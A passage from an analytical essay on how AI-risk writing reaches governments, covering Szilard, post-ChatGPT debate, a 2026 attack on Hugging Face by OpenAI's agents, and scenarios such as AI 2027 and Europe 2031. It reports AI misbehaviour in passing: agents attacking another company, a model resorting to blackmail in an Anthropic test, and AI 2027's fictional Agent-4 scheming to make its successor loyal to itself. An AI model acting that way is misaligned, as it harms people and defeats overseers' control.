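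The letter led to a committee, which authorised $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) gives more credit to a 1941 British government report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took that report to Roosevelt and in a single meeting secured approval for a vast expansion of the work.

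Bush disregarded an unofficial version of the British report and acted only when the document arrived through official channels months later. This resembles an author-swap study, although Bush had also commissioned other reviews in the meantime. It suggests that inside a government, an institution's authority can matter more than a scientist's fame. Bush had reason to rely on official channels, since he was sorting through many proposals from people who all claimed that their idea would win the war.

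Szilard had even less success when he urged restraint. In 1945, he tried to see President Truman to argue against using the bomb on Japan, but the White House sent him to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state. Szilard warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's wish to take part in policymaking had made an "unfavorable impression" on him. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr fared no better, though he had a Nobel Prize. He met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to urge openness with the Soviet Union, and the two leaders then agreed to put him under surveillance.

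Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who studied these episodes, concluded that people can reliably affect decisions only if they are the ones making them, and that prestige, expertise, access and good arguments are not enough even in combination. The cases strongly support the weaker claim that a respected scientist can get a hearing and still fail to change the decision. An unknown physicist with the same fears probably wouldn't have got a committee or a meeting with Byrnes, so the cases don't show that standing is useless.

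Generalising from a few wartime failures is also risky. Szilard and Bohr wanted governments to give up a military advantage, or at least to share a secret, and Truman and Churchill might have refused anyone who proposed that. Scientists who worked on nuclear arms control did better in the early 1970s, as Belfield's example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows, and some of their ideas went back to Szilard.

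Szilard had more success after the war, when he stopped relying on private meetings. He helped found several organisations of scientists and campaigned in the press and in Washington against military control of atomic energy. Congress gave control to a civilian commission in 1946. Palladium attributes his later success mostly to organisation, since during the war he could get his colleagues to sign petitions but had no strong backing and nothing to bargain with.

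## Whether timing decides it

Szilard's success after the war may have owed as much to timing as to organisation. In 1939 he had to explain a bomb that existed only in theory. By 1946 everyone had heard of Hiroshima, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy whether or not Szilard campaigned. How people respond to a warning about AI might similarly depend on what has happened shortly before they read it.

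An attention shock creates demand for explanations. Journalists need an expert by the afternoon, and officials need a briefing by the end of the week. Nobody can write something like Carlsmith's report in a week, so journalists and officials use what already exists. A shock can also make an old analysis more believable, because an author who described something similar years earlier now seems to have predicted it. On this view, a clear, testable analysis by an author with excellent credentials can still be ignored simply because nothing alarming happened that year.

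Timing could matter in at least three ways. Publishing just after a shock may help, because readers are looking for something new on the subject. Having a text ready beforehand may help instead, because the people who need it can't wait for one to be written. Or a shock may lift every analysis about equally. In that case, timing would explain why AI risk gets more attention in some years than in others, but not why one analysis does better than another.

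A shock that increases every analysis's readership by the same proportion could still bring only some of them to government. Suppose two analyses have 1,000 and 100 readers, and a shock triples both audiences, to 3,000 and 300. If a minister's staff notice only documents with at least 2,000 readers, only the first analysis reaches the minister. So even if a document reached government only after a shock, its readership may not have grown proportionally more than its rivals' did.

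### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied how the debate changed in Swedish newspapers. They found 318 opinion pieces mentioning AI between 2000 and late October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these among themselves and sorted them into pieces without a core argument about risk, pieces about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and pieces about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

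The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, with the largest increase for short-term risk and a more modest one for long-term risk. Over the whole period, 31 pieces were about short-term risk, 11 were about long-term risk and 32 were about neither. This is some evidence that ChatGPT helped warnings about bias and jobs more than warnings about extinction.

The evidence is weak, though, and Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't report how often the three readers would have agreed about the same article. Eleven pieces in more than two decades is very few, and the comparison is between running totals. If almost no pieces about long-term risk had appeared before ChatGPT, that category could have grown proportionally faster while adding fewer articles.

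Who wrote the pieces is perhaps more informative. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. None of the 14 pieces by politicians covered that subject, and none of the computer scientists wrote about it either. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11. In a small country, one person who is ready to write about extinction can account for a good part of the apparent public response to a shock.

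Research suggests that risk was already a common theme in news coverage of AI before ChatGPT. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise a study by Dennis Nguyen, which found that 47% of the AI articles in a mostly American sample explicitly discussed risks. The share had fallen by the end of his data, in 2020–2021. But he counted risks such as surveillance, cybercrime and biased data, so his figures don't measure interest in catastrophe.

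The most famous text published soon after ChatGPT's release was the pause letter of March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The institute published the letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the signatories included AI researchers and chief executives. Critics replied quickly. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, and her co-authors called for attention to present dangers instead. Yudkowsky thought a pause was not enough and argued for shutting down AI development.

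The pause letter is probably the best example of a text that benefited from appearing just after a shock. But the arguments on all sides were older than ChatGPT, and what was new was mainly the demand for a six-month pause. The letter also had famous signatories, so timing can't explain all the attention it got. Despite that attention, no frontier lab stopped training.

The Swedish debate started before the letter. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten printed a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed another whose title translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". Moa Johansson co-wrote both the second article and the Swedish study, so a colleague classified that article.

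The shock led to many meetings in Washington. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports three briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the 2023–2024 Congress. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap of ideas it thought both parties could consider. But Congress had still not passed major AI legislation by February 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

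The European Union passed an AI law in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore doesn't explain the law's origin, although Bruinsma and colleagues present the law as a response to the debate about AI risk that followed ChatGPT. Legislators were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out, and in 2023 the European Parliament added rules for the kind of model behind it. This fits the idea that a shock helps people who already have a draft.

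The ten documents compared here give little support to the idea that an analysis has to appear just after a shock. Six came out before ChatGPT. The earliest of the other four, *Situational Awareness*, came out eighteen months after ChatGPT, and *AI 2027* reached Vance more than two years after it. The ten are not a fair sample, and long analyses take time to write, but missing the first year after ChatGPT doesn't seem to have hurt any of them much.

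### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents is a second test. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the company's technical report. This time politicians had proposals ready. Democrats had been campaigning on AI regulation since at least February. Five weeks before the disclosure, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described competing plans, including a bipartisan draft.

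| 2026 | Response | What it seems to have drawn on |
|---|---|---|
| By early September | More than 1,300 computer scientists call for a slowdown | A demand that dates from at least March 2023 |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence | His own earlier call for a pause, and admissions by company leaders |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a global slowdown | His own earlier warnings |
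| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | Recent events, and familiar ideas about audits |
| Mid-October | The government's new Super Intelligence Force orders a report on AI risk | Recent events; it wanted a new analysis |
| Autumn | House Democrats ask labs to report incidents within 48 hours | Recent events, described in older terms |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Mostly other issues |

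The right-hand column is inferred from press accounts, which rarely record what a senator's staff had been reading. Officials and executives may have used analyses they didn't mention.

Sanger and Volz write in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the scientists' letter deliberately echoed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. The signatories wanted the industry to slow down and the government to step in. The Future of Life Institute had asked for much the same in 2023, so the attack gave people an occasion to repeat an earlier demand.

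Sanders also had his proposal ready. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes his call for a pause as "renewed". He justified it by saying that the heads of AI companies acknowledged they were losing control of their technology. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, Sanders used the resignation in the same way, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. He relied on insiders' admissions rather than the chain of reasoning in a book like *Superintelligence*. This may be the slow, conceptual kind of research use that Weiss described.

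The attack can't have introduced Amodei to the subject, because he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. Sanger and Volz write that his essay repeated earlier concerns more urgently. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. The summer's events didn't give him the analysis, though they may have changed what he thought was worth saying in public.

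The White House accord is the clearest case of a response that didn't depend on accepting the argument about catastrophe. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Less than three weeks before Trump signed it, a reporter asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he said, "No, I don't have any." Some of the executives who signed, including Amodei and Musk, had been warning of catastrophe for years. So some signatories could have been acting on an old analysis while others were responding to little more than that summer's difficulties.

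The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the force commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. People had been writing about all three risks for years. Officials may prefer an analysis they have ordered themselves, much as Vannevar Bush waited for the official copy of the British report on the atomic bomb. If that is common, an existing analysis may help mainly by supplying the headings for a government's own report.

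The House Democrats' request suggests something similar. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes it as covering "misalignment and safety incidents" at five frontier labs. The request's 48-hour deadline is plainly a reaction to recent incidents. But officials could have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security breach, and "misalignment" is a word from the older analyses. Weiss's account would lead one to look for vocabulary first.

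One Republican's record gives slightly better evidence that preparation helps. In June 2025, more than a year before the attack, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked witnesses at a House hearing how automating AI research might surprise the United States, as thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts. By October 2026 he was a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. His interest in advanced AI clearly predates the attack, though his question doesn't prove that the hearing led him to support the bill.

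It is also doubtful that the attack moved Congress by itself. Sanger and Volz reported in mid-September that until the previous week, many lawmakers had thought about AI mostly in connection with data centres, which were unpopular with voters. That was almost two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Democrats and some Republicans reacted strongly only after Coxon's resignation. The August recess may explain part of the delay, and OpenAI didn't publish its detailed report until late August. But an insider's account of what the events meant seems to have moved lawmakers in a way that the events alone had not.

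People want an explanation after a shock, but not necessarily the one that safety researchers have prepared. Opponents of regulation had explanations ready too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation designed to scare the public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears.

### An election about other things

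The November elections probably did more for the prospects of AI legislation than any response in the table, though AI was not the main reason for the result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll result combines two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about superintelligence.

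Other observers give AI a smaller role. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it didn't decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the nearest thing to AI on the ballot was local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Wiblin wants much stricter AI laws, while Cato opposes a national ban on data centres and would leave such decisions to local communities, but neither describes the election as a vote on catastrophic risk.

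The attack may also have affected fundraising in the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety-minded groups were raising and spending millions. Hashim attributes this above all to the summer's incidents. But he also says the fund had alienated donors with partisan moves and angered OpenAI's staff, and it is hard to say how donors would have acted without the attack.

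A swing over other issues can therefore open a policy window for AI, as Kingdon's theory allows. Analysts can't predict such a swing or take credit for it. They can only have something ready, and even then the window may be narrow. Supporters of an AI bill need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. As of early December, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI in response to the attack.

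### Whether anyone has to be hurt first

A more pessimistic view is that governments act only after real harm, so trying to persuade them beforehand is mostly wasted effort. Aviation and nuclear safety are the usual examples, and Sanger and Volz add another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to act on even a 1% chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear weapon. Twenty-five years later, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction had drawn almost no substantive response from Washington. The comparison suggests that governments respond more to past harm than to the probability of future harm, though people also disagree much more about Hubinger's figure than about whether terrorists are dangerous.

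Wiblin holds a milder version of this view. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and that overcoming Trump's opposition will probably take another demonstration at least as shocking. He also argues that if politicians may soon be ten or a hundred times more willing to act, people should draft good laws now, while they have time to get them right.

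Some people who lobby governments about AI believe persuasion was already working before the attack. They cite an estimate that about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months.

The estimate's arithmetic has a problem. If "a handful" means five, the count doubled three times in about 40 months to reach 40, or once every 13 months. Doubling every five and a half months would have taken it past 535, the total membership of Congress, by about spring 2026. The faster rate can therefore describe only recent growth, and a rate based on a few dozen people over a short period is not very reliable.

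The estimate also seems to count anyone who has ever raised the subject, so it couldn't fall when people lost interest and would give a passing remark the same weight as a bill. "AGI or loss of control" also covers people with very different worries. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described humanity fighting a rogue AI army, then turned to China's attempt to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). The total would include politicians who have concluded that America must build AGI first as well as those who want to stop it.

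The figures appear to come from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that wants politicians to take these risks seriously. Mark Beall, its president of government affairs, was a witness at the June 2025 hearing, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members asking him about superintelligence and loss of control. Such statements are genuine, but politicians made some of them because an advocate was there to question. That is a good result for advocacy, but it makes the tracker a poor measure of how interested politicians would be without it.

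*What Washington Says About AGI* gives a separate, lower count. It used one AI model to search for public statements by every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. It found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, and no substantial statements about AI from 151. At least two of the 20, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned only about losing a race with China. Its author calls the exercise subjective and noisy.

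The counts also differ on partisanship. *What Washington Says About AGI* found no party divide in who took AGI seriously, while NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views on AI now largely follow party lines. Both could be right, because NOTUS looked at opinions about AI and its regulation in general, and a Republican can take AGI seriously and still oppose new rules.

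Despite these faults, the counts show that at least a couple of dozen members talked about advanced AI without waiting for a disaster. At the June 2025 hearing, for example, members used existing research. Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic paper in which a model resorted to blackmail in a test. Ten months later, at a House roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Neither event followed an attack by rogue agents, but both came well after ChatGPT, and the roundtable took place in the spring when Anthropic's Mythos model was alarming people in Washington. These politicians may therefore have needed a shock before they discussed the subject, although they didn't need to see harm first.

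The executive order that followed Mythos is stronger evidence that governments can act before anyone is hurt. Trump signed it early in the summer, before the Hugging Face attack, because of what a model could do rather than damage it had done. The order set up a 30-day safety review of new frontier models, but it was a cautious step because the review is voluntary and excludes models that anyone can download.

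The new Congress may provide a better test of whether it helps to have a text ready. Sanders plans to bring back his bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan bill, in the first few months of the year. If a law passes, researchers can compare its wording with the drafts circulating in June 2026, before the attack. Long shared passages would suggest that having drafts ready helped, while a law written from scratch would suggest that the attack mattered and the drafts did not.

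## Length, format and memorable wording

A draft prepared before a crisis helps only if people under pressure read and understand it. A legislative aide with one free evening can't read 165 pages, so the usual advice is to be brief. A short text is easier to forward, quote and translate, and it gives sceptics less to object to. The one-sentence statement on extinction reached the European Parliament in under four months.

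People often call a document "short" when they mean something else about it. Length is the amount of reading, and technical difficulty is what a reader has to know beforehand. A document has narrative form if it describes events in order, usually happening to somebody. It may also have a name or image that people can repeat without having read it. The table gives rough judgements of these four properties for five of the documents.

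| Document | Length | Technical difficulty | Form | What people repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | About 350 pages | High | Argument | A machine that turns everything into paperclips |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | About 30 pages | High for outsiders | Argument with examples | A cleaning robot that cheats |
| *Situational Awareness* | About 165 pages | Moderate | Argument, with some story | The title; AI progress as a child growing up |
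| *Gradual Disempowerment* | About 20 pages | Moderate | Argument | The title |
| *AI 2027* | About 70 pages | Low in the story, high in the supplements | Story | The year; a company called OpenBrain |

CBS News could still present the shortest of the five to viewers as unheard of, so brevity and a catchy title were evidently not enough to bring it a mass audience. The longest is famous, but its paperclip example takes ten seconds to explain, and presumably many people who can explain it have never opened the book.

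### A long essay in short pieces

*Situational Awareness* was taken up despite its length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, put it online in June 2024. It is 165 pages long and takes five and a half hours to read at two minutes a page.

The central argument of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" requires some arithmetic. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were worth roughly another threefold. Together, that is about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He then added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own. But he also compared the models to children, so readers can skip the arithmetic and repeat the argument without technical knowledge. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a bright high-school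 student, and argued that another jump of the same size was due by 2027.

Aschenbrenner also made the length easier to manage by dividing the text into essays that could stand alone, putting an overview in front, and discussing it for more than four hours on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast when it came out. That September, Ivanka Trump recommended it on X. Investors gave him over a billion dollars to manage in a fund named after the essay. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar, though it is unclear whether the commissioners got the idea from him.

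This shows that a 165-page work can still get attention, at least when the author also offers several shorter versions, but not how many people read to the end. Length may even have helped by making the work look thorough, but nobody has tested that.

### Where people met AI 2027

*AI 2027* is shorter than Aschenbrenner's essay and much more of a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin in mid-2025, with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito, and move forward a few months at a time. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds the world's biggest data centres and stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. Later that year, staff find evidence that Agent-4, the AI now doing most of their research, plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

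The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 succeeds, and the successor reassures everyone until it no longer needs people, then kills them. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee cuts Agent-4 off from the memory its copies share, and the company builds systems that are easier to understand. The president also forces OpenBrain's main American rivals to sell it most of their computing power.

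*AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). They wrote it one period at a time, pausing at the strangest parts to play war games. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining.

The launch on 3 April 2025 was nearly as elaborate. Kokotajlo and Alexander appeared on Patel's podcast, and Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario in the New York Times. The website offered the text, a PDF, an audio version and a video. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors to the site and 166,000 viewers of the Patel interview. Team members also went on Glenn Beck's conservative show and the legal podcast Lawfare, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. One YouTuber's page-by-page recap of the scenario got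 575 comments.

Not everyone who visited the *AI 2027* website read the scenario. If one visitor in twenty reached either ending, that would be about 50,000 people, less than a third of the number who watched the interview. Later that year, a video retelling from the careers charity 80,000 Hours drew several million views. Most people who know *AI 2027* therefore probably know it through someone else's version. This only partly fits the fifth explanation, because these people encountered a plot that others could retell, and the 70 pages may have mattered mainly to those who retold it.

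Vance may be an exception. He told Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, that he had read the paper but had not listened to Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo, released six days earlier. Evidence that a senior politician has read a paper is rarely more direct than this, though politicians sometimes say they have read something when an aide has summarised it.

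Kokotajlo himself spoke to Congress sixteen months later. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reprints his five-minute talk on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He didn't mention *AI 2027*. He talked about the attack on Hugging Face, and warned that companies automating their own research would end up with swarms of agents hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs. He asked for more transparency and for limits on the share of computing power that goes into AI research. He put that share at around half for OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested cutting it to, for example, 10%.

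He described the same danger as the scenario, without the dates and characters. It's hard to say how much the scenario helped get him invited. Even without it, his resignation from OpenAI and a summer of news about rogue agents gave the senators reasons to call him, though far fewer of them would probably have known his name.

### The plot survives, the argument changes

Retelling can distort an analysis's message. Critics complain that many readers, Vance among them, came away from *AI 2027* with a warning about China. When Vance expressed doubts about a pause, he also worried that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by Beijing. Yet in the scenario's ending where everyone dies, OpenBrain keeps going out of fear of China.

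The critics blame the thriller plot. Most of the action comes from an arms race, which is more exciting than a committee discussing whether a model is trustworthy. Only American AI is ever safe in the story, so a reader can easily conclude that winning and safety are the same thing. The slowdown ending supports that reading to some extent, because America has to be ahead to slow down without losing the race.

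A kinder interpretation is that Vance hardly needed a scenario to give him the idea, since Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade. He also didn't dismiss a pause, though he easily could have. But we don't know what he thought before he read the scenario, so we can't tell from his remarks whether it moved him in either direction. His remarks do show that a very senior reader could take in the whole plot and give the race with China more weight than it was meant to have.

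Disclaimers did not prevent this. Kokotajlo and colleagues state near the top that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", but a ten-minute video is likely to cut a sentence like that first.

### A market scare

Two scenarios published in 2026 spread very fast, and neither is mainly about AI taking over. They help separate the effect of format from that of subject.

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" with Alap Shah on Sunday 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In this scenario, AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers, who stop spending, which hurts the companies they bought from. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%.

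On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1%. The Dow Jones index lost 821.9 points, or 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, suggesting that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". By Thursday, Fortune reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a detailed rebuttal.

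The firm's reputation with the general public probably doesn't explain this, since Greenberg, who writes a newsletter for stock-pickers, noted that many if not most people had never heard of it. The format may not explain it either, because the fall may have had other causes. City AM mentions uncertainty about trade and pressure from new AI tools, and FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asks whether the fall was about AI. Falls of 1% happen many times in a typical year, and journalists have to give a cause for each one. A better test would be whether shares in the companies named in the memo fell further than shares in similar companies it left out.

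Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the episode to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who took it for news of a Martian invasion. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The comparison may therefore be better than Krugman intended, since in both cases part of what spread was a story about other people's reactions. Traders who didn't believe the memo could still have sold on Monday because they expected others to sell.

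### Europe in 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) deliberately copied the format of *AI 2027*, which it credits as a major inspiration. It came out on 11 June and is about 18,000 words long. One main character, a European Commission official named Caroline, fails to convince her superiors that AI matters. Another gets rich in Silicon Valley. By 2031, the American government can threaten to cut off the computing power Europe depends on, and the EU gives up control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the world's chipmakers need.

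*Europe2031* is written as a story because its authors wanted readers to feel AI's impact "in your bones". One of them, Daan Juijn, told Science|Business that they hoped to wake up the continent (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). A professional writer, Tom Chivers, turned a dry outline into prose and recorded it as audio. The site also has a short summary, and an Austrian magazine ran a 15-minute version (Chivers 2026, in *Europe2031*). Vivid documents often have publicity plans too, and in the acknowledgements the authors call one adviser's help with media outreach "instrumental".

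Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that Brussels technology circles were all talking about *Europe 2031* within two weeks. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* cites Guardian reporting that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial British-German talks. The policy writer Frederike writes in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* that within weeks, people in the closed-door meetings she attended stopped asking how Europe could become sovereign and started insisting that it needed access to the best American models, whatever it took.

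This is stronger evidence of political uptake than a page count, but it comes from a few observers, and nobody can trace any decision to the scenario. People at the meetings may also have agreed less than they appeared to. Frederike writes that after nearly every meeting, somebody quietly gave her their card and asked to learn more about the subject.

Events also helped. The Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty the week before the scenario's release. Schaefer reports that two days after the release, the US government demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners from using its latest Fable model. The authors had not expected Europe to lose access to frontier models until 2029. Juijn also thinks the story appealed to a frustration with Brussels that many people already felt. A dull report making the same claims that week might also have done fairly well.

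As with *AI 2027*, part of the message did not reach some readers. In the questions and answers next to the story, the authors explain that they believe there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, possibly causing human extinction, and that they want a strong Europe partly to reduce that risk. Critics who read the story itself, such as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, saw a call for Europe to copy America's huge data centres despite the consequences for safety.

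The resources a proposal needs are also hard to fit into a story. The authors want 15% of the world's AI computing power to be in Europe by 2031. Frederike works out that this would take about 55 gigawatts, up from 2 today, and would use more electricity in a year than Germany did in 2024. A reader can follow Caroline's story to the end without thinking about the power stations this would require.

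### Experiments on sharing and persuasion

Case histories like these can't separate a good story from a good launch. Experiments can, though hardly any of them are about AI.

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles from the autumn of 2008, about one in five of which made the newspaper's most-emailed list. They rated how strongly each article evoked particular emotions and adjusted for factors such as how prominently the newspaper displayed it.

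| Emotion, one standard deviation stronger | Change in the odds of making the list | Chance for an article that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | 25% |
| Awe | +30% | 25% |
| Anxiety | +21% | 23% |
| Sadness | −16% | 17% |

Berger and Milkman argue that anger, awe and anxiety arouse people, which makes them more likely to pass things on, while sadness makes them passive. They supported this with small experiments. In one, people were more willing to share a story about an airline damaging a passenger's guitar when the story made them angrier. Longer articles were also emailed more often than short ones, although editors may give more space to interesting subjects.

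If this applies to AI, a takeover story should spread better than an account of people slowly losing their place in the world, because the takeover is frightening and the slow decline is mostly sad. That is a guess, and an effect of five percentage points, though useful to a newspaper, is far too small to explain why one document reached a vice president and another didn't.

Clicking may also work differently from sharing. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 headlines from experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, for example from 1.50% to about 1.53%. But words expressing sadness increased clicks and words expressing fear reduced them, nearly the opposite of what Berger and Milkman's findings would suggest.

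Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined dozens of studies and found that reading a story moves people's beliefs and attitudes somewhat towards the view expressed in it, with correlations of just under 0.2. Most of the comparisons were with people who had not read the story, so this isn't evidence that stories persuade better than arguments. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers comparing anecdotes with statistics, and found that anecdotes persuade better when the subject involves a severe threat, while statistics persuade better when readers are less emotionally involved. A catastrophe caused by AI is a severe threat, but it may feel too remote for readers to react to it as one.

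The best test of AI messages on the public is probably *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern in every group. So a few words can move opinion a little, at least for the length of a survey. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject but not the format, and nobody seems to have compared how readers respond to the same AI argument as a story and as a paper.

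AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* suggests that the extinction argument did well with politicians and journalists because they found it more relatable than statistical bias. Ordinary people in the experiments did not find it more relatable, and Swedish opinion writers in 2023 also wrote more about present harms than about extinction, though politicians may be different.

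### Forecast, fiction or advocacy

Some critics object to the scenario format itself, which they see as advocacy presented as a forecast. In Sun's summary of the case against *AI 2027*, the scenario hides how much people can still decide and uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. The linguist Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, calls such documents "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" that borrows an imaginary world from writers like Bostrom and is intended to influence policymakers. Gizmodo's writer, who once published a book of hypothetical disasters, says that authors choose an apocalypse and work backwards. He had told his own readers not to base decisions on the book, but they asked him for advice anyway.

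Kokotajlo replies that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, while he and his co-authors were trying to guess what would happen. They worked forwards and added a hopeful "slowdown" ending only after finishing the catastrophic "race" ending. If that is accurate, the Gizmodo writer's description is wrong about the race ending but closer to the truth about the slowdown, because they decided they wanted a better outcome before writing it. *Europe 2031* is openly advocacy, since its authors deny that it is a prediction and say they want to shake Europe into action.

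Good intentions don't prevent false certainty, however. The probabilities of a story's events multiply like those of Carlsmith's premises, so twenty steps at 90% each have only a 12% chance of all happening. Yet detail makes a story easier to believe. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A typical answer was 0.14%. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break would follow. They typically said 0.47%, even though this can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

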